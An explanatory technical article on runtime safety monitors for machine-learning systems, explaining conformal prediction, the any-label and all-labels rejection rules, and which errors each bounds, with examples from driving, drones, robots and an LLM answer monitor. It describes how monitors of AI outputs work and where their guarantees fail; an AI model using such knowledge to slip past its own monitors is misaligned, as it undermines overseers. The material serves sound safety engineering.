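# When a safety monitor should reject an output: abstention rules, conformal prediction and the trade between hazards caught and outputs rejected

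## What does a safety monitor decide, and what makes a label plausible?

A safety monitor is a component that checks each output of another model at run time and either rejects it or allows the rest of the system to act on it. The monitor does not correct the model. The other model may be a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, a system that locates the runway for a landing aircraft, or a language model whose answer could help someone do harm.

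Models that have been tested before release still need monitors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. A model that learns from examples has no full specification to test against, no test set covers everything a camera may record, and neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. The last problem also undermines the simplest monitor, which would trust the model's stated confidence. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used two vision-language models, which take in images and text together, to predict whether a simulated car's planned path would end in a collision. With no further calibration, one model flagged 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision, and the other flagged 39.1%.

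### After a rejection

A rejection hands control to something other than the model. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the system most commonly switches to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect component. Such a controller is hard to build when only a neural network can interpret the camera image, so many vehicles fall back on a human driver or an emergency stop. The driver may have too little time to react, though, and braking hard on a motorway can itself cause an accident. For some faults, the system can react more mildly by consulting a backup sensor, looking again at higher resolution, or using a coarser label, such as "vehicle" when it cannot tell a car from a truck. For a language model, the fallback may be a refusal or a human reviewer.

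A monitor that rejects every output lets no hazard through, but it also keeps the car from driving. Engineers call a system's ability to do its job its availability, and a good monitor raises safety without reducing availability much. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measurements: the hazard that the monitor removes (safety gain), the hazard that remains (residual hazard), and the performance that the system loses because of the monitor (availability cost). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model, so any increase in safety gain reduces residual hazard by the same amount, usually with some loss of availability. In the simplest version, for a classifier, each missed error adds to residual hazard and each needless rejection adds to availability cost. The formalism also allows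 for needless rejections that are themselves unsafe, like the stop on the motorway.

Safety monitors can greatly reduce a system's availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports tests on vision-based landing, where a small object detector made errors on roughly 20% of the images. A stack of three kinds of monitor correctly rejected about half of the error sources but reduced availability by about 0.3. Adding monitors caught more errors and reduced availability further. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also treats a driving monitor's unnecessary interventions as a loss of available perception.

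### Counting the errors

To count errors, we need to say which outputs a monitor should reject. A hazard label is one that, if true, would make it right to reject the output under review. All other labels are benign. Marques and colleagues label a planned driving path UNSAFE if it leads to a collision and SAFE if it does not, so UNSAFE is the hazard label. The choice of hazard labels is a judgement about the whole system. A perception model that labels a tree as a street lamp has made an error, but the car may drive exactly as it would have anyway. Many studies nevertheless count every model error as something to reject, so their figures are hard to compare with those for a monitor that checks for particular hazards.

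Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are truly hazardous, with this result:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly hazardous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly benign | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of hazardous outputs that the monitor rejects, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of hazardous outputs that it accepts, 2 of 20, or 10%. The false-rejection rate is the share of benign outputs that it rejects, 49 of 980, or 5%. The rejection rate is the share of all outputs that it rejects, 67 of 1,000, or 6.7%, which leaves an acceptance rate of 93.3%.

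These figures can be misleading when hazards are rare. In the table, a false-rejection rate of only 5% means that 49 of the 67 rejections are false, because benign outputs outnumber hazardous ones by 49 to 1. Accuracy is also misleading, because the monitor in the table treats 949 of 1,000 outputs correctly, while one that never rejects anything would treat 980 correctly. A detection rate means little without the false-rejection rate, since a monitor that rejects everything has a rate of 100% for both.

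### Models that may decline to answer

In selective prediction, also known as classification with a reject option, a model may return no label when its label is likely to be wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. It describes such a model as a predictor, which picks a label, and a rejector, which decides whether to release it. Under Chow's rule, the rejector withholds the label whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold should reduce errors among the answers but leave more inputs unanswered. Two numbers therefore describe a selective model: its error rate on the inputs it answers and the share of inputs it answers.

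The miss rate differs from both of these numbers. In the table above, the error rate among accepted outputs is 2 in 933, about 0.2%, while the miss rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. Both rates count the same two outputs but divide by very different totals, so a selective model can have a low error rate among accepted outputs and still let through a large share of a rare hazard. Guerin and colleagues note that work on selective prediction uses "coverage" for the region of inputs where the monitor does not reject the output. Conformal prediction gives the word another meaning, explained below, so "acceptance rate" is a clearer name for the share of outputs that get through.

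### From scores to plausible labels

At run time nobody knows the true label, so a monitor has to work with the labels that might be true. A classifier's probabilities do not by themselves show which labels those are. If a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.34, whether that label is plausible depends on how often the network is wrong when it produces numbers like 0.34.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on. The method uses the network's own record to determine which labels are plausible for each input. It returns these labels as a prediction set, which contains every label it cannot rule out at a chosen significance level ε (α in many papers).

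The original form of the method refits the model for every candidate label, which is slow. A later variant, split conformal prediction, fits the model once and leaves it alone, so it suits a monitor that sits outside a finished model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number s(x, y) that grows as the label y fits the input x less well. A usual choice for classifiers is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
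2. Take n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. They form the calibration set. Compute the score of each example with its true label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and keep the labels whose score is no larger than the threshold.

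The calibration examples have to be ones the model was not trained on, because a model tends to fit its training data too closely. Its scores on that data would be too low, which would make the threshold too low.

A monitor for a car's camera might have three labels, "empty road", "plastic bag" and "pedestrian", and be calibrated on nine examples. In increasing order, their scores are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.88. The last score comes from an image in which the model gave the true label a probability of only 0.12. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is the ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8th smallest score, which is 0.70. Any label with a probability of at least 0.30 is therefore plausible.

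For a new image, the model gives "plastic bag" 0.56, "pedestrian" 0.34 and "empty road" 0.10. The scores are 0.44, 0.66 and 0.90. The first two are below 0.70, so the prediction set is {plastic bag, pedestrian}. The most probable label is harmless, but given the calibration data, the monitor cannot rule out a pedestrian. Whether it should reject the plan to drive on depends on its rejection rule.

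The same set can be reached through p-values, one for each label:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value for a label means that, if the label were correct, the input would be stranger than nearly everything in the calibration set. Here three calibration scores are at least 0.44, so "plastic bag" gets (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4. "Pedestrian" gets 0.3 and "empty road" gets 0.1. The prediction set consists of the labels whose p-value is larger than ε, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this always gives the same set as the threshold. A practical advantage of p-values is that one calculation shows the level at which each label would drop out. They are not probabilities of the labels and need not add up to one (here they add up to 0.8).

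### The coverage guarantee and its one assumption

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Split conformal prediction guarantees that it is at least 1 − ε. To prove this, we add the new input's score, computed with its true label, to the n calibration scores and sort the list. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. The prediction set contains the true label whenever that score is among the k smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉. The probability of this is k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − ε, and ties can only raise it. In the example, k/(n+1) is 8/10.

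The argument also explains the n + 1 in the formula. With 100 calibration examples and ε = 0.1, the formula gives the 91st smallest score, for coverage of 91/101, or about 90.1%. Using the 90th would give 90/101, or about 89.1%, which is too low. When no two scores tie, coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(n+1).

The guarantee assumes that the new case is "of the same kind" as the calibration cases, which means that they are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, as with a shuffled deck of cards. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. If the calibration cases come from driving on summer days and the new case comes from driving on a winter night, they are not exchangeable, and the guarantee can fail.

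*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that once the predictor is fixed, the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeable scores and not on a correct model. A bad model makes the sets less precise, because its high calibration scores raise the threshold and let in more labels. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a method could achieve coverage trivially by listing every label every time, much as a monitor could catch every hazard by rejecting every output. Conformal prediction does this when the calibration set is too small. If ε is below 1/(n+1), the formula requires a score ranked above all n calibration scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and every label stays in. With nine examples, that happens at any ε below 0.1.

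The guarantee averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over new inputs, so a monitor calibrated only once may fall short of its target coverage if that set is an unlucky one. For independent draws from one source, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of long-run coverage across calibration sets. If (n+1)(1−ε) is a whole number and no scores tie, it is a beta distribution with mean 1 − ε and variance ε(1−ε)/(n+2). For the nine examples above, the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, and a monitor designed for 80% coverage has about a 7% chance of real coverage below 60%. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 points with 100 examples and just under 1 point with 1,000. A designer who wants to be nearly sure of reaching the target can calibrate at a somewhat smaller ε than the target requires.

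### Coverage on average and coverage for each label

The guarantee so far is an average over all inputs, whatever their true label, so it can hold even when the prediction sets for rare hazards are mostly wrong. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 outputs were hazardous. At ε = 0.05, average coverage allows 50 prediction sets that lack the true label. All 20 hazardous cases could be among them, and coverage would still be at least 95%. This is plausible because a model usually has the fewest training examples of the rarest label and gives it the least reliable probabilities.

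Label-conditional coverage closes the gap. It requires that, for every label y separately,

P(prediction set contains y | true label is y) ≥ 1 − ε

The only change to the procedure is that, to test whether "pedestrian" is plausible, the monitor compares that label's score only with the scores of calibration images that really show pedestrians. Each label y therefore has its own threshold, the ⌈(n_y + 1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest score among the n_y calibration images whose true label is y. Exchangeability is still the only assumption.

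However, this method needs enough calibration examples of each label. Suppose only three of the nine images in the example had shown a pedestrian. At ε = 0.2 the formula would require the fourth smallest of three scores, which doesn't exist, so "pedestrian" would go into every prediction set, whatever the camera recorded. The method can rule out a label only if it has at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples of that label, which is 19 at ε = 0.05 and 99 at ε = 0.01. If 2% of outputs are hazardous and belong to a single hazard label, someone has to label about 950 outputs to find 19 examples, and nearly 5,000 to find 99.

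Even then, the guarantee holds for pedestrians in general, not for the pedestrian in a particular image. Designers can split the data further, for example into day and night, and calibrate within each group. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when inputs vary continuously, coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual input without further assumptions about the data or prediction sets too large to be informative.

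A driving experiment by Marques and colleagues shows how much the separate thresholds matter. Their monitor raises an alarm whenever UNSAFE is in the prediction set. They set ε at 0.1 and tested about 15,000 simulated frames, 2,489 of them unsafe. When both labels shared one final threshold, the monitor caught 70.9% of the unsafe frames with one vision-language model and 66.7% with the other. With a threshold for each label, it caught 89.6% and 88.4%, close to the 90% it was calibrated for. The calibration data did not contain the test scenarios, so exchangeability was doubtful, as they concede, and the result is an observation about one simulator, not an instance of the theorem. Separate thresholds also raised the false-rejection rate from 15.4% to 51.8% with the first model and from 11.9% to 44.5% with the second, so the monitor stopped the car on about half of the safe paths.

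## Which rules turn a set of plausible labels into a rejection?

The driving monitor of Marques and colleagues raises an alarm even when the prediction set contains both SAFE and UNSAFE. A more lenient monitor could raise an alarm only when the set contains UNSAFE alone. Because their rejection rules differ, the two monitors could treat many frames differently even with the same model, calibration data and significance level.

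Let C be the prediction set and R the set of hazard labels. Designers can choose among four simple rules:

- The any-label rule rejects an output if C and R have at least one label in common (C ∩ R ≠ ∅).
- The all-labels rule rejects an output only if every label in C is also in R (C ⊆ R).
- The top-label rule rejects an output if the most probable label is in R. It ignores the rest of C.
- The single-label rule rejects an output unless C contains exactly one label (|C| ≠ 1). It ignores R.

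### A landing zone with four possible labels

Suppose a drone has to make an emergency landing and its planner proposes a patch of ground. The output under review is this proposal to land. A classifier examines a camera image of the patch. Its possible labels are grass and gravel, which are benign, and road and people, which are the hazard labels.

The hazard labels depend on how the drone lands. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) describe a drone that comes down under a parachute, so they accept zones with people in them and forbid roads, cars and buildings. Their system ranks several candidate zones, and the monitor checks them in order until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes a system that tries again after a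 rejection, or aborts the flight if another trial would not be safe.

In the four-label example, image A has p-values of 0.40 for grass, 0.12 for gravel, 0.06 for road and 0.02 for people. Image B has 0.30 for road, 0.15 for people, 0.04 for grass and 0.005 for gravel. The most probable label is grass for A and road for B. A label is plausible if its p-value is larger than ε, so the rules give these results:

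| Image | ε | Plausible labels | Any-label | Top-label | All-labels | Single-label |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | grass, gravel, road, people | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| A | 0.05 | grass, gravel, road | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| A | 0.10 | grass, gravel | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| A | 0.20 | grass | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| B | 0.01 | road, people, grass | reject | reject | accept | reject |
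| B | 0.05 | road, people | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| B | 0.10 | road, people | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| B | 0.20 | road | reject | reject | reject | accept |

At ε = 0.05, the any-label rule rejects image A because road is still in the set, although grass fits the image much better. At ε = 0.01, the all-labels rule accepts image B and lets the drone land. The classifier ranks road first and people second, but grass stays in the set with a p-value of 0.04, and the all-labels rule accepts any set that contains a benign label.

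The single-label rule gives two odd results. For image A at ε = 0.10, it rejects {grass, gravel}, although the drone could land on either. For image B at ε = 0.20, it accepts {road} because only one label is left. Accepting {road} makes sense in classification with a reject option, where the output is the label itself, because the classifier reports "road" and the planner looks elsewhere. If the output is a proposal to land, the designer has to add a check that the one remaining label is benign.

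*Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024) builds this check into its definition of a "conformal safety region". For a classifier with one safe and one unsafe label, the region consists of the inputs whose prediction set contains the safe label and nothing else. With several benign labels, a designer could accept any non-empty set that contains only benign labels, which would let the drone land when the set is {grass, gravel}.

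One of the monitors that Guerin and colleagues tested on their drone in effect applies the any-label rule to each pixel. For each pixel in a zone, it collects the labels to which the network gives a probability above a threshold. If there are several, it replaces them with the narrowest category that covers them all. The monitor rejects the zone if any pixel ends up as "unsafe" or "any". Doubt between "tree" and "human" does not cause a rejection, because both fall under "safe", but doubt between "tree" and "road" does, because they share only the category "any". The threshold applies to the network's own probabilities, so the monitor lacks the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction.

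### Why stricter rules both catch more and block more

In the table, the any-label rule rejects everything that the top-label rule rejects, and the top-label rule rejects everything that the all-labels rule rejects. This always holds if C contains the top label, which we can call t. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the all-labels rule rejects an output. Then every label in C is in R. Since t is in C, t is in R, so the top-label rule rejects the output too.
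2. Suppose the top-label rule rejects an output. Then t is in R. Since t is also in C, the two sets have at least t in common, so the any-label rule rejects the output too.

This reasoning holds whatever the true label is, so it applies separately to truly hazardous and truly benign outputs. The any-label rule therefore has the highest detection rate of the three (or ties for it), and also the highest false-rejection rate. The all-labels rule has the lowest of both, so none of the three can beat another on both measures.

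Changing ε does not change this order. The top-label rule doesn't use ε, so at any level, as long as t stays in the set, the any-label rule rejects at least as much as the top-label rule and the all-labels rule rejects at most as much. The single-label rule does not fit this order. It rejects image A at ε = 0.10, when the other three accept it, and accepts image B at ε = 0.20, when the other three reject it.

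The proof works only if t is in C. If the score is one minus the model's probability and all labels share a threshold, the most probable label has the lowest score, so it is in every non-empty set. If each label has its own threshold, a non-empty set can leave out the most probable label. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) show in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that when the true probabilities are known, sets with a separate probability cutoff for each label achieve the required coverage for every label with the fewest labels on average.

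Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 for grass and 0.30 for road, and an image gets 0.55 for grass, 0.40 for road and almost nothing for the other labels. Only road meets its cutoff, so C is {road}. The all-labels rule rejects this output, but the top-label rule accepts it. The any-label rule still rejects everything that the all-labels rule does, because a non-empty set inside R shares a label with R. A designer can restore the full order by adding the top label to every set, which can only raise coverage, or by redefining the top label as the one with the largest p-value.

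### Rejecting by p-value

The any-label and all-labels rules can both be applied without the full prediction set. The any-label rule rejects an output if the largest p-value among the hazard labels is above ε. The all-labels rule rejects it if the largest p-value among the benign labels is at or below ε. These two p-values are 0.06 and 0.40 for image A, and 0.30 and 0.04 for image B.

Some monitors calculate only one of the two p-values. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a warning system for test pilots that predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and compares it with the nearest unsafe and safe states in its data. This gives a p-value for "unsafe", and the pilot aborts the manoeuvre if this p-value exceeds ε. The system therefore follows the any-label rule without needing to test whether "safe" is plausible.

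*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the opposite test for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. A detector scores the robot's progress at each moment, and higher scores mean that failure is more likely. The calibration set contains only successful runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is too high for a successful run. The monitor follows the all-labels rule, since it rejects only when the one benign label, "success", is implausible.

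The two rules limit different errors, and the choice between them therefore also affects which data a designer must collect. If each label is calibrated on its own examples, the any-label rule needs examples of hazards, while the all-labels rule needs examples of normal operation, which are usually much easier to find.

A monitor may also have to check several possible actions, each of which is dangerous in different circumstances. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) simulates an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway and can go left, right or straight ahead. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, which together give 15 possible states, and conformal prediction turns the estimate into a set of plausible states. The monitor allows an action only if it is safe enough in every plausible state.

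This is the any-label rule with a separate R for each action, containing the states where that action is too risky. Sometimes every action is too risky in at least one plausible state, so the rule rejects them all. The aircraft could then take another reading, stop or alert a person. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) applies the same rule to decisions in general and excludes a decision if any outcome in the prediction set would make it unsafe.

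### When no label is plausible

Suppose a third image shows a pond, which is not among the classifier's labels. The p-values are 0.03 for grass, 0.02 for gravel, 0.02 for road and 0.01 for people. At ε = 0.05, the prediction set is empty.

The any-label rule, normally the most cautious of the three, accepts this output because an empty set has no label in common with R, so the drone lands in the pond. The all-labels rule, normally the most lenient, rejects it. An empty set contains no benign label, so the statement "every plausible label is a hazard label" is vacuously true. The top-label rule also lets the drone land, because grass has the highest probability, and the single-label rule rejects the output.

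A designer therefore has to decide separately how to handle empty sets, and published monitors differ. The monitor of Marques and colleagues lets an empty set pass because the set does not contain UNSAFE. The formula of Scarbro and colleagues, read literally, allows every action when the set of states is empty, because it contains no state that would forbid one. The conformal safety region excludes inputs with empty sets.

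The rule in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) has a third verdict, "ambiguous", for an empty set. It reports a fault if the set contains any fault label and normal operation if the set contains only normal labels. The paper claims that the chance of a false alarm is below ε, but this does not follow, because its proof counts only the cases in which the true label is missing from the set. If image A really shows grass, the set at ε = 0.05 contains the true label, but the any-label rule still rejects the landing because the set also contains road.

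How best to treat an empty set depends partly on why it is empty. Sadinle and colleagues give three causes: the permitted error rate is high, the classes are easy to tell apart, or the input fits none of them. If the classes are easy to tell apart, a high ε can produce an empty set even for an ordinary input. An image with a p-value of 0.15 for grass and near zero for the other labels has an empty set at ε = 0.20, but it is much less unusual than the pond, whose largest p-value is 0.03.

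Sadinle and colleagues propose two ways to fill empty sets. The quick method inserts the label that an ordinary classifier would choose, so it would label the pond "grass" and let the drone land. The other method gradually lowers the labels' cutoffs until no input has an empty set, adding as few labels as possible.

For a safety monitor, the simplest convention is to reject every output whose label set is empty. This adds a limited number of rejections. An empty set never contains the true label, so if coverage is at least 1 − ε, at most a share ε of inputs have empty sets on average. With this convention, the any-label rule accepts an output only if at least one label is plausible and all the plausible labels are benign. It then rejects everything the all-labels rule rejects, including the pond.

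### When every wrong label is a hazard

Many monitors are meant to reject any wrong label, which is a broader task than keeping a drone off roads. The output is then a label ŷ, and R contains every label except ŷ. Suppose that ŷ is the classifier's top label and that C contains it.

The any-label rule now rejects the output if C contains any label besides ŷ. It accepts only if C = {ŷ}, which makes it the same as the single-label rule. The all-labels rule rejects only if ŷ is not in C, meaning the output itself is implausible. If every non-empty set contains the top label, this can happen only when C is empty. The top-label rule never rejects, because the top label is the output, which is not in R.

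For image A at ε = 0.10, the output is "grass" and the plausible labels are grass and gravel. If the monitor checks whether the label is correct, gravel counts as a hazard label, because "grass" would be wrong if the patch were gravel. The any-label rule therefore rejects the output, which is reasonable for this monitor but needless for one that checks whether the landing is safe.

The any-label and single-label rules also give different results when C contains a single label other than ŷ. This can happen when ŷ and C come from different models or when each label has its own threshold. If the output is "grass" and C is {road}, the any-label and all-labels rules reject the output, but the single-label rule accepts it because C contains only one label.

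Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, apply the all-labels rule for misclassification to malware detection. Malware authors keep changing their programs to avoid detection, so a classifier gradually becomes less reliable. The paper's system calculates the p-value of the label that the classifier chose, which the paper calls its credibility. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, the system quarantines the app until an expert can examine it.

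Barbero and colleagues also measure confidence, which is one minus the largest p-value among the other labels. Rejecting an output when its confidence is below 1 − ε amounts to the any-label rule, because some other label then has a p-value above ε. For image A, "grass" has a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.88. For image B, "road" has a credibility of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.85. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe the single-label rule in terms of the two largest p-values. The rule accepts an input when ε is at least the second-largest p-value and below the largest, so it accepts image A when 0.12 ≤ ε < 0.40.

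### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a model to withhold its answer. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies in a region where the model cannot reliably find the right label. The classes may overlap there, or the model may be too simple to separate them, and more training data will not necessarily help. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from the training examples, perhaps because a sensor is broken or the world has changed since training.

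Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, who study classifiers with two labels, match these reasons to the size of the prediction set. They attribute a rejection to ambiguity if both labels are plausible and to novelty if neither is. On this reading, a misclassification monitor that uses the all-labels rule rejects only novel inputs, provided that every non-empty set contains the top label. With the any-label rule, it rejects ambiguous inputs, and also novel ones if the designer has chosen to reject empty sets.

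Empty sets and sets with several labels may call for different responses. *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a monitor for a robot that follows a wall using 24 ultrasound sensors. The monitor raises an alarm in both cases but gives a different signal for each. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) assumes that a person steps in when several labels are plausible. It also cites earlier work in which the system keeps querying its sensors until only one label remains. A drone that cannot tell grass from a road could likewise fly lower and take another picture, but a better picture of a pond would still not fit any of the four labels.

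Marques and colleagues similarly suggest that a car could respond one way to an ordinary alarm and another way when both SAFE and UNSAFE are plausible. This would affect many decisions, because with one of their two models both labels were plausible in 37.6% of the test frames.

The size of the set is only a rough guide to the cause, though. Suppose the score is one minus the model's probability, and calibration sets the cutoff at a probability of 0.55. An image that gets 0.48 for grass and 0.46 for road then has an empty set, even though it is clearly ambiguous. Sadinle and colleagues recommend their gradual method because it can find ambiguous inputs among those with empty sets. A score based on the distance to known examples of each label should separate the two cases better, since an input between two classes is close to both and a novel input is far from all of them.

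The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A neural network may give a pond a probability of 0.99 for grass, so the prediction set is {grass} and all four rules accept it. A rejector that relies on the classifier's output cannot catch this error if that output looks normal. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe rejectors that ignore the classifier and compare the input with the training data. Designers typically use these only to detect novel inputs, because they cannot tell where the classifier confuses one label with another. A drone that may fly over ponds could use one as a filter before the classifier and apply the any-label rule to the images that pass.

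## Which errors does each rule bound?

Suppose the patch of ground in the drone's camera image is really a road. Under the any-label rule, the drone can land there only if the prediction set contains no hazard label, so the true label, "road", must be missing. Conformal prediction leaves out the true label with probability at most ε, so these landings must be rare. Under the all-labels rule, the drone lands whenever the set contains "grass", even if it also contains "road", so ε does not limit how often the drone lands on a road. It limits how often the drone refuses to land on a patch that is really grass.

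### The two bounds

Let Y be the true label, C the prediction set and R the set of hazard labels. For the any-label rule, the bound on misses takes three steps:

1. A miss is an output that is hazardous and accepted. So Y is in R, and C and R have no label in common.
2. If Y were in C, then C and R would have Y in common. So Y is missing from C.
3. Misses therefore happen only when the prediction set lacks the true label: P(hazardous and accepted) ≤ P(Y ∉ C) ≤ ε.

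For the all-labels rule, the same reasoning gives a bound on false rejections:

1. A false rejection is an output that is benign and rejected. So Y is not in R, and every label in C is in R.
2. If Y were in C, it would also be in R. So Y is missing from C.
3. Therefore P(benign and rejected) ≤ P(Y ∉ C) ≤ ε.

Both proofs hold for any model, however inaccurate. They also hold if the monitor rejects every output whose prediction set is empty, because these rejections can only reduce misses under the any-label rule, and the all-labels rule already rejects such outputs.

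The probabilities in these bounds are joint probabilities, which count errors as a share of all outputs. A miss rate counts them as a share of the hazardous outputs only. To bound the miss rate, the monitor needs label-conditional coverage, which gives, for every hazard label y,

P(accepted | Y = y) ≤ P(y ∉ C | Y = y) ≤ ε

The overall miss rate averages the left-hand side over the hazard labels, weighted by how often each occurs, so it is also at most ε. Likewise, label-conditional coverage of the benign labels keeps the false-rejection rate of the all-labels rule at or below ε.

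### The errors that coverage does not limit

A classifier that cannot tell grass from road might give the set {grass, road} for every image of either. Coverage is then 100%, because the true label is always in the set. But the all-labels rule accepts every road image, so its miss rate is 100%, and the any-label rule rejects every grass image, so its false-rejection rate is 100%.

A mixed set contains at least one hazard label and at least one benign label. If the any-label rule rejects a benign output, either the set is missing the true label or the set is mixed. With label-conditional coverage, the false-rejection rate is therefore at most ε plus the share of benign outputs with mixed sets. Similarly, the miss rate of the all-labels rule is at most ε plus the share of hazardous outputs with mixed sets. Conformal prediction does not limit how common mixed sets are. Their share depends on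 how well the score separates hazardous from benign cases, and a designer has to measure it on labelled test data.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. A verifier scores each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. If the designer sets the threshold using only safe answers, the monitor follows the all-labels rule with "safe" as the only benign label, and the guarantee limits false rejections.

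In one test, a monitor checked solutions to mathematics problems by the small model Mistral-7B, and a wrong solution counted as unsafe. The designers allowed a false-rejection rate of about 30%, whichever scores the monitor used. The monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions using scores from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps, but only about 50% using Mistral's own token probabilities.

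Schirmer and colleagues also set the threshold using unsafe answers, which makes the monitor an any-label rule and limits the miss rate. They knew of no earlier language-model monitor with a guarantee on misses. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but when that level was low, the monitor rejected many correct solutions. The false-rejection rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral, which solved 26%.

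Several robot monitors have only the guarantee on false rejections, because their designers calibrate them on successful runs. For example, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both limit the chance that the monitor flags a successful run as a failure. This guarantee protects availability, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet it, so it is no evidence that the monitor catches failures.

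### Why rare hazards need their own calibration

Let π be the prevalence of hazards, meaning the share of all outputs that are truly hazardous. Under the any-label rule with average coverage,

miss rate = P(hazardous and accepted) / π ≤ ε / π

With π = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, as in the earlier example, the right-hand side is 2.5, so a monitor could miss every hazard and still satisfy the bound. To limit the miss rate to 10% through average coverage alone, the designer would need ε = 0.002 and would have to know that the prevalence was at least 2%.

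The all-labels rule has no such problem, because benign outputs are common. Its false-rejection rate is at most ε / (1 − π), which is 0.05 / 0.98, or about 5.1%. The table shows the highest error rates that each guarantee allows at a prevalence of 2% and ε = 0.05:

| Rule | Error rate | Average coverage | Label-conditional coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Any-label | Miss rate | 100% | 5% |
| Any-label | False-rejection rate | 100% | 100% |
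| All-labels | Miss rate | 100% | 100% |
| All-labels | False-rejection rate | 5.1% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and real monitors usually do better. In the driving experiment of Marques and colleagues, about 16% of the test frames were unsafe, so average coverage at ε = 0.1 would have allowed a miss rate of up to 62%. With one threshold shared by both labels, the monitor missed about 30% of the unsafe frames, about half the bound but three times the 10% a reader might expect from ε.

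The gap can be large even when neither label is rare. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested prediction sets on emails, about two-fifths of them spam. At ε = 0.05 with average calibration, the sets omitted the true label for 3.6% of the ordinary email and 9.1% of the spam, averaged over eight runs. When he calibrated each label separately, the figures were 5.1% and 5.2%.

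### How many accepted outputs are hazardous?

An operator may want to know how likely it is that an output is hazardous once the monitor has accepted it. Neither rule bounds this probability directly. For the any-label rule with average coverage, dividing the joint probability by the acceptance rate A gives

P(hazardous | accepted) = P(hazardous and accepted) / A ≤ ε / A

The same division gives an upper bound on the error rate of a classifier that answers only when exactly one label is plausible. The acceptance rate is easy to measure because counting accepted outputs doesn't require labeling them.

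The bound is often weak, though. A monitor that accepts 93.3% of outputs, like the one in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs, has a bound of 0.1 / 0.933, or 10.7%, at ε = 0.1. Only 2% of the 1,000 outputs were hazardous, so the bound is higher than the hazard rate with no monitor at all. The bound also gets weaker as the monitor rejects more. At ε = 0.05, a monitor that accepts only one output in five has a bound of 25%.

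Label-conditional coverage gives a much tighter bound if the designer knows the prevalence, π. The probability that an output is both hazardous and accepted is then at most επ, so the share of hazards among accepted outputs is at most επ / A. For the same monitor at ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.933, or about 0.2%. If the designer underestimates the prevalence, the bound is too low by the same factor.

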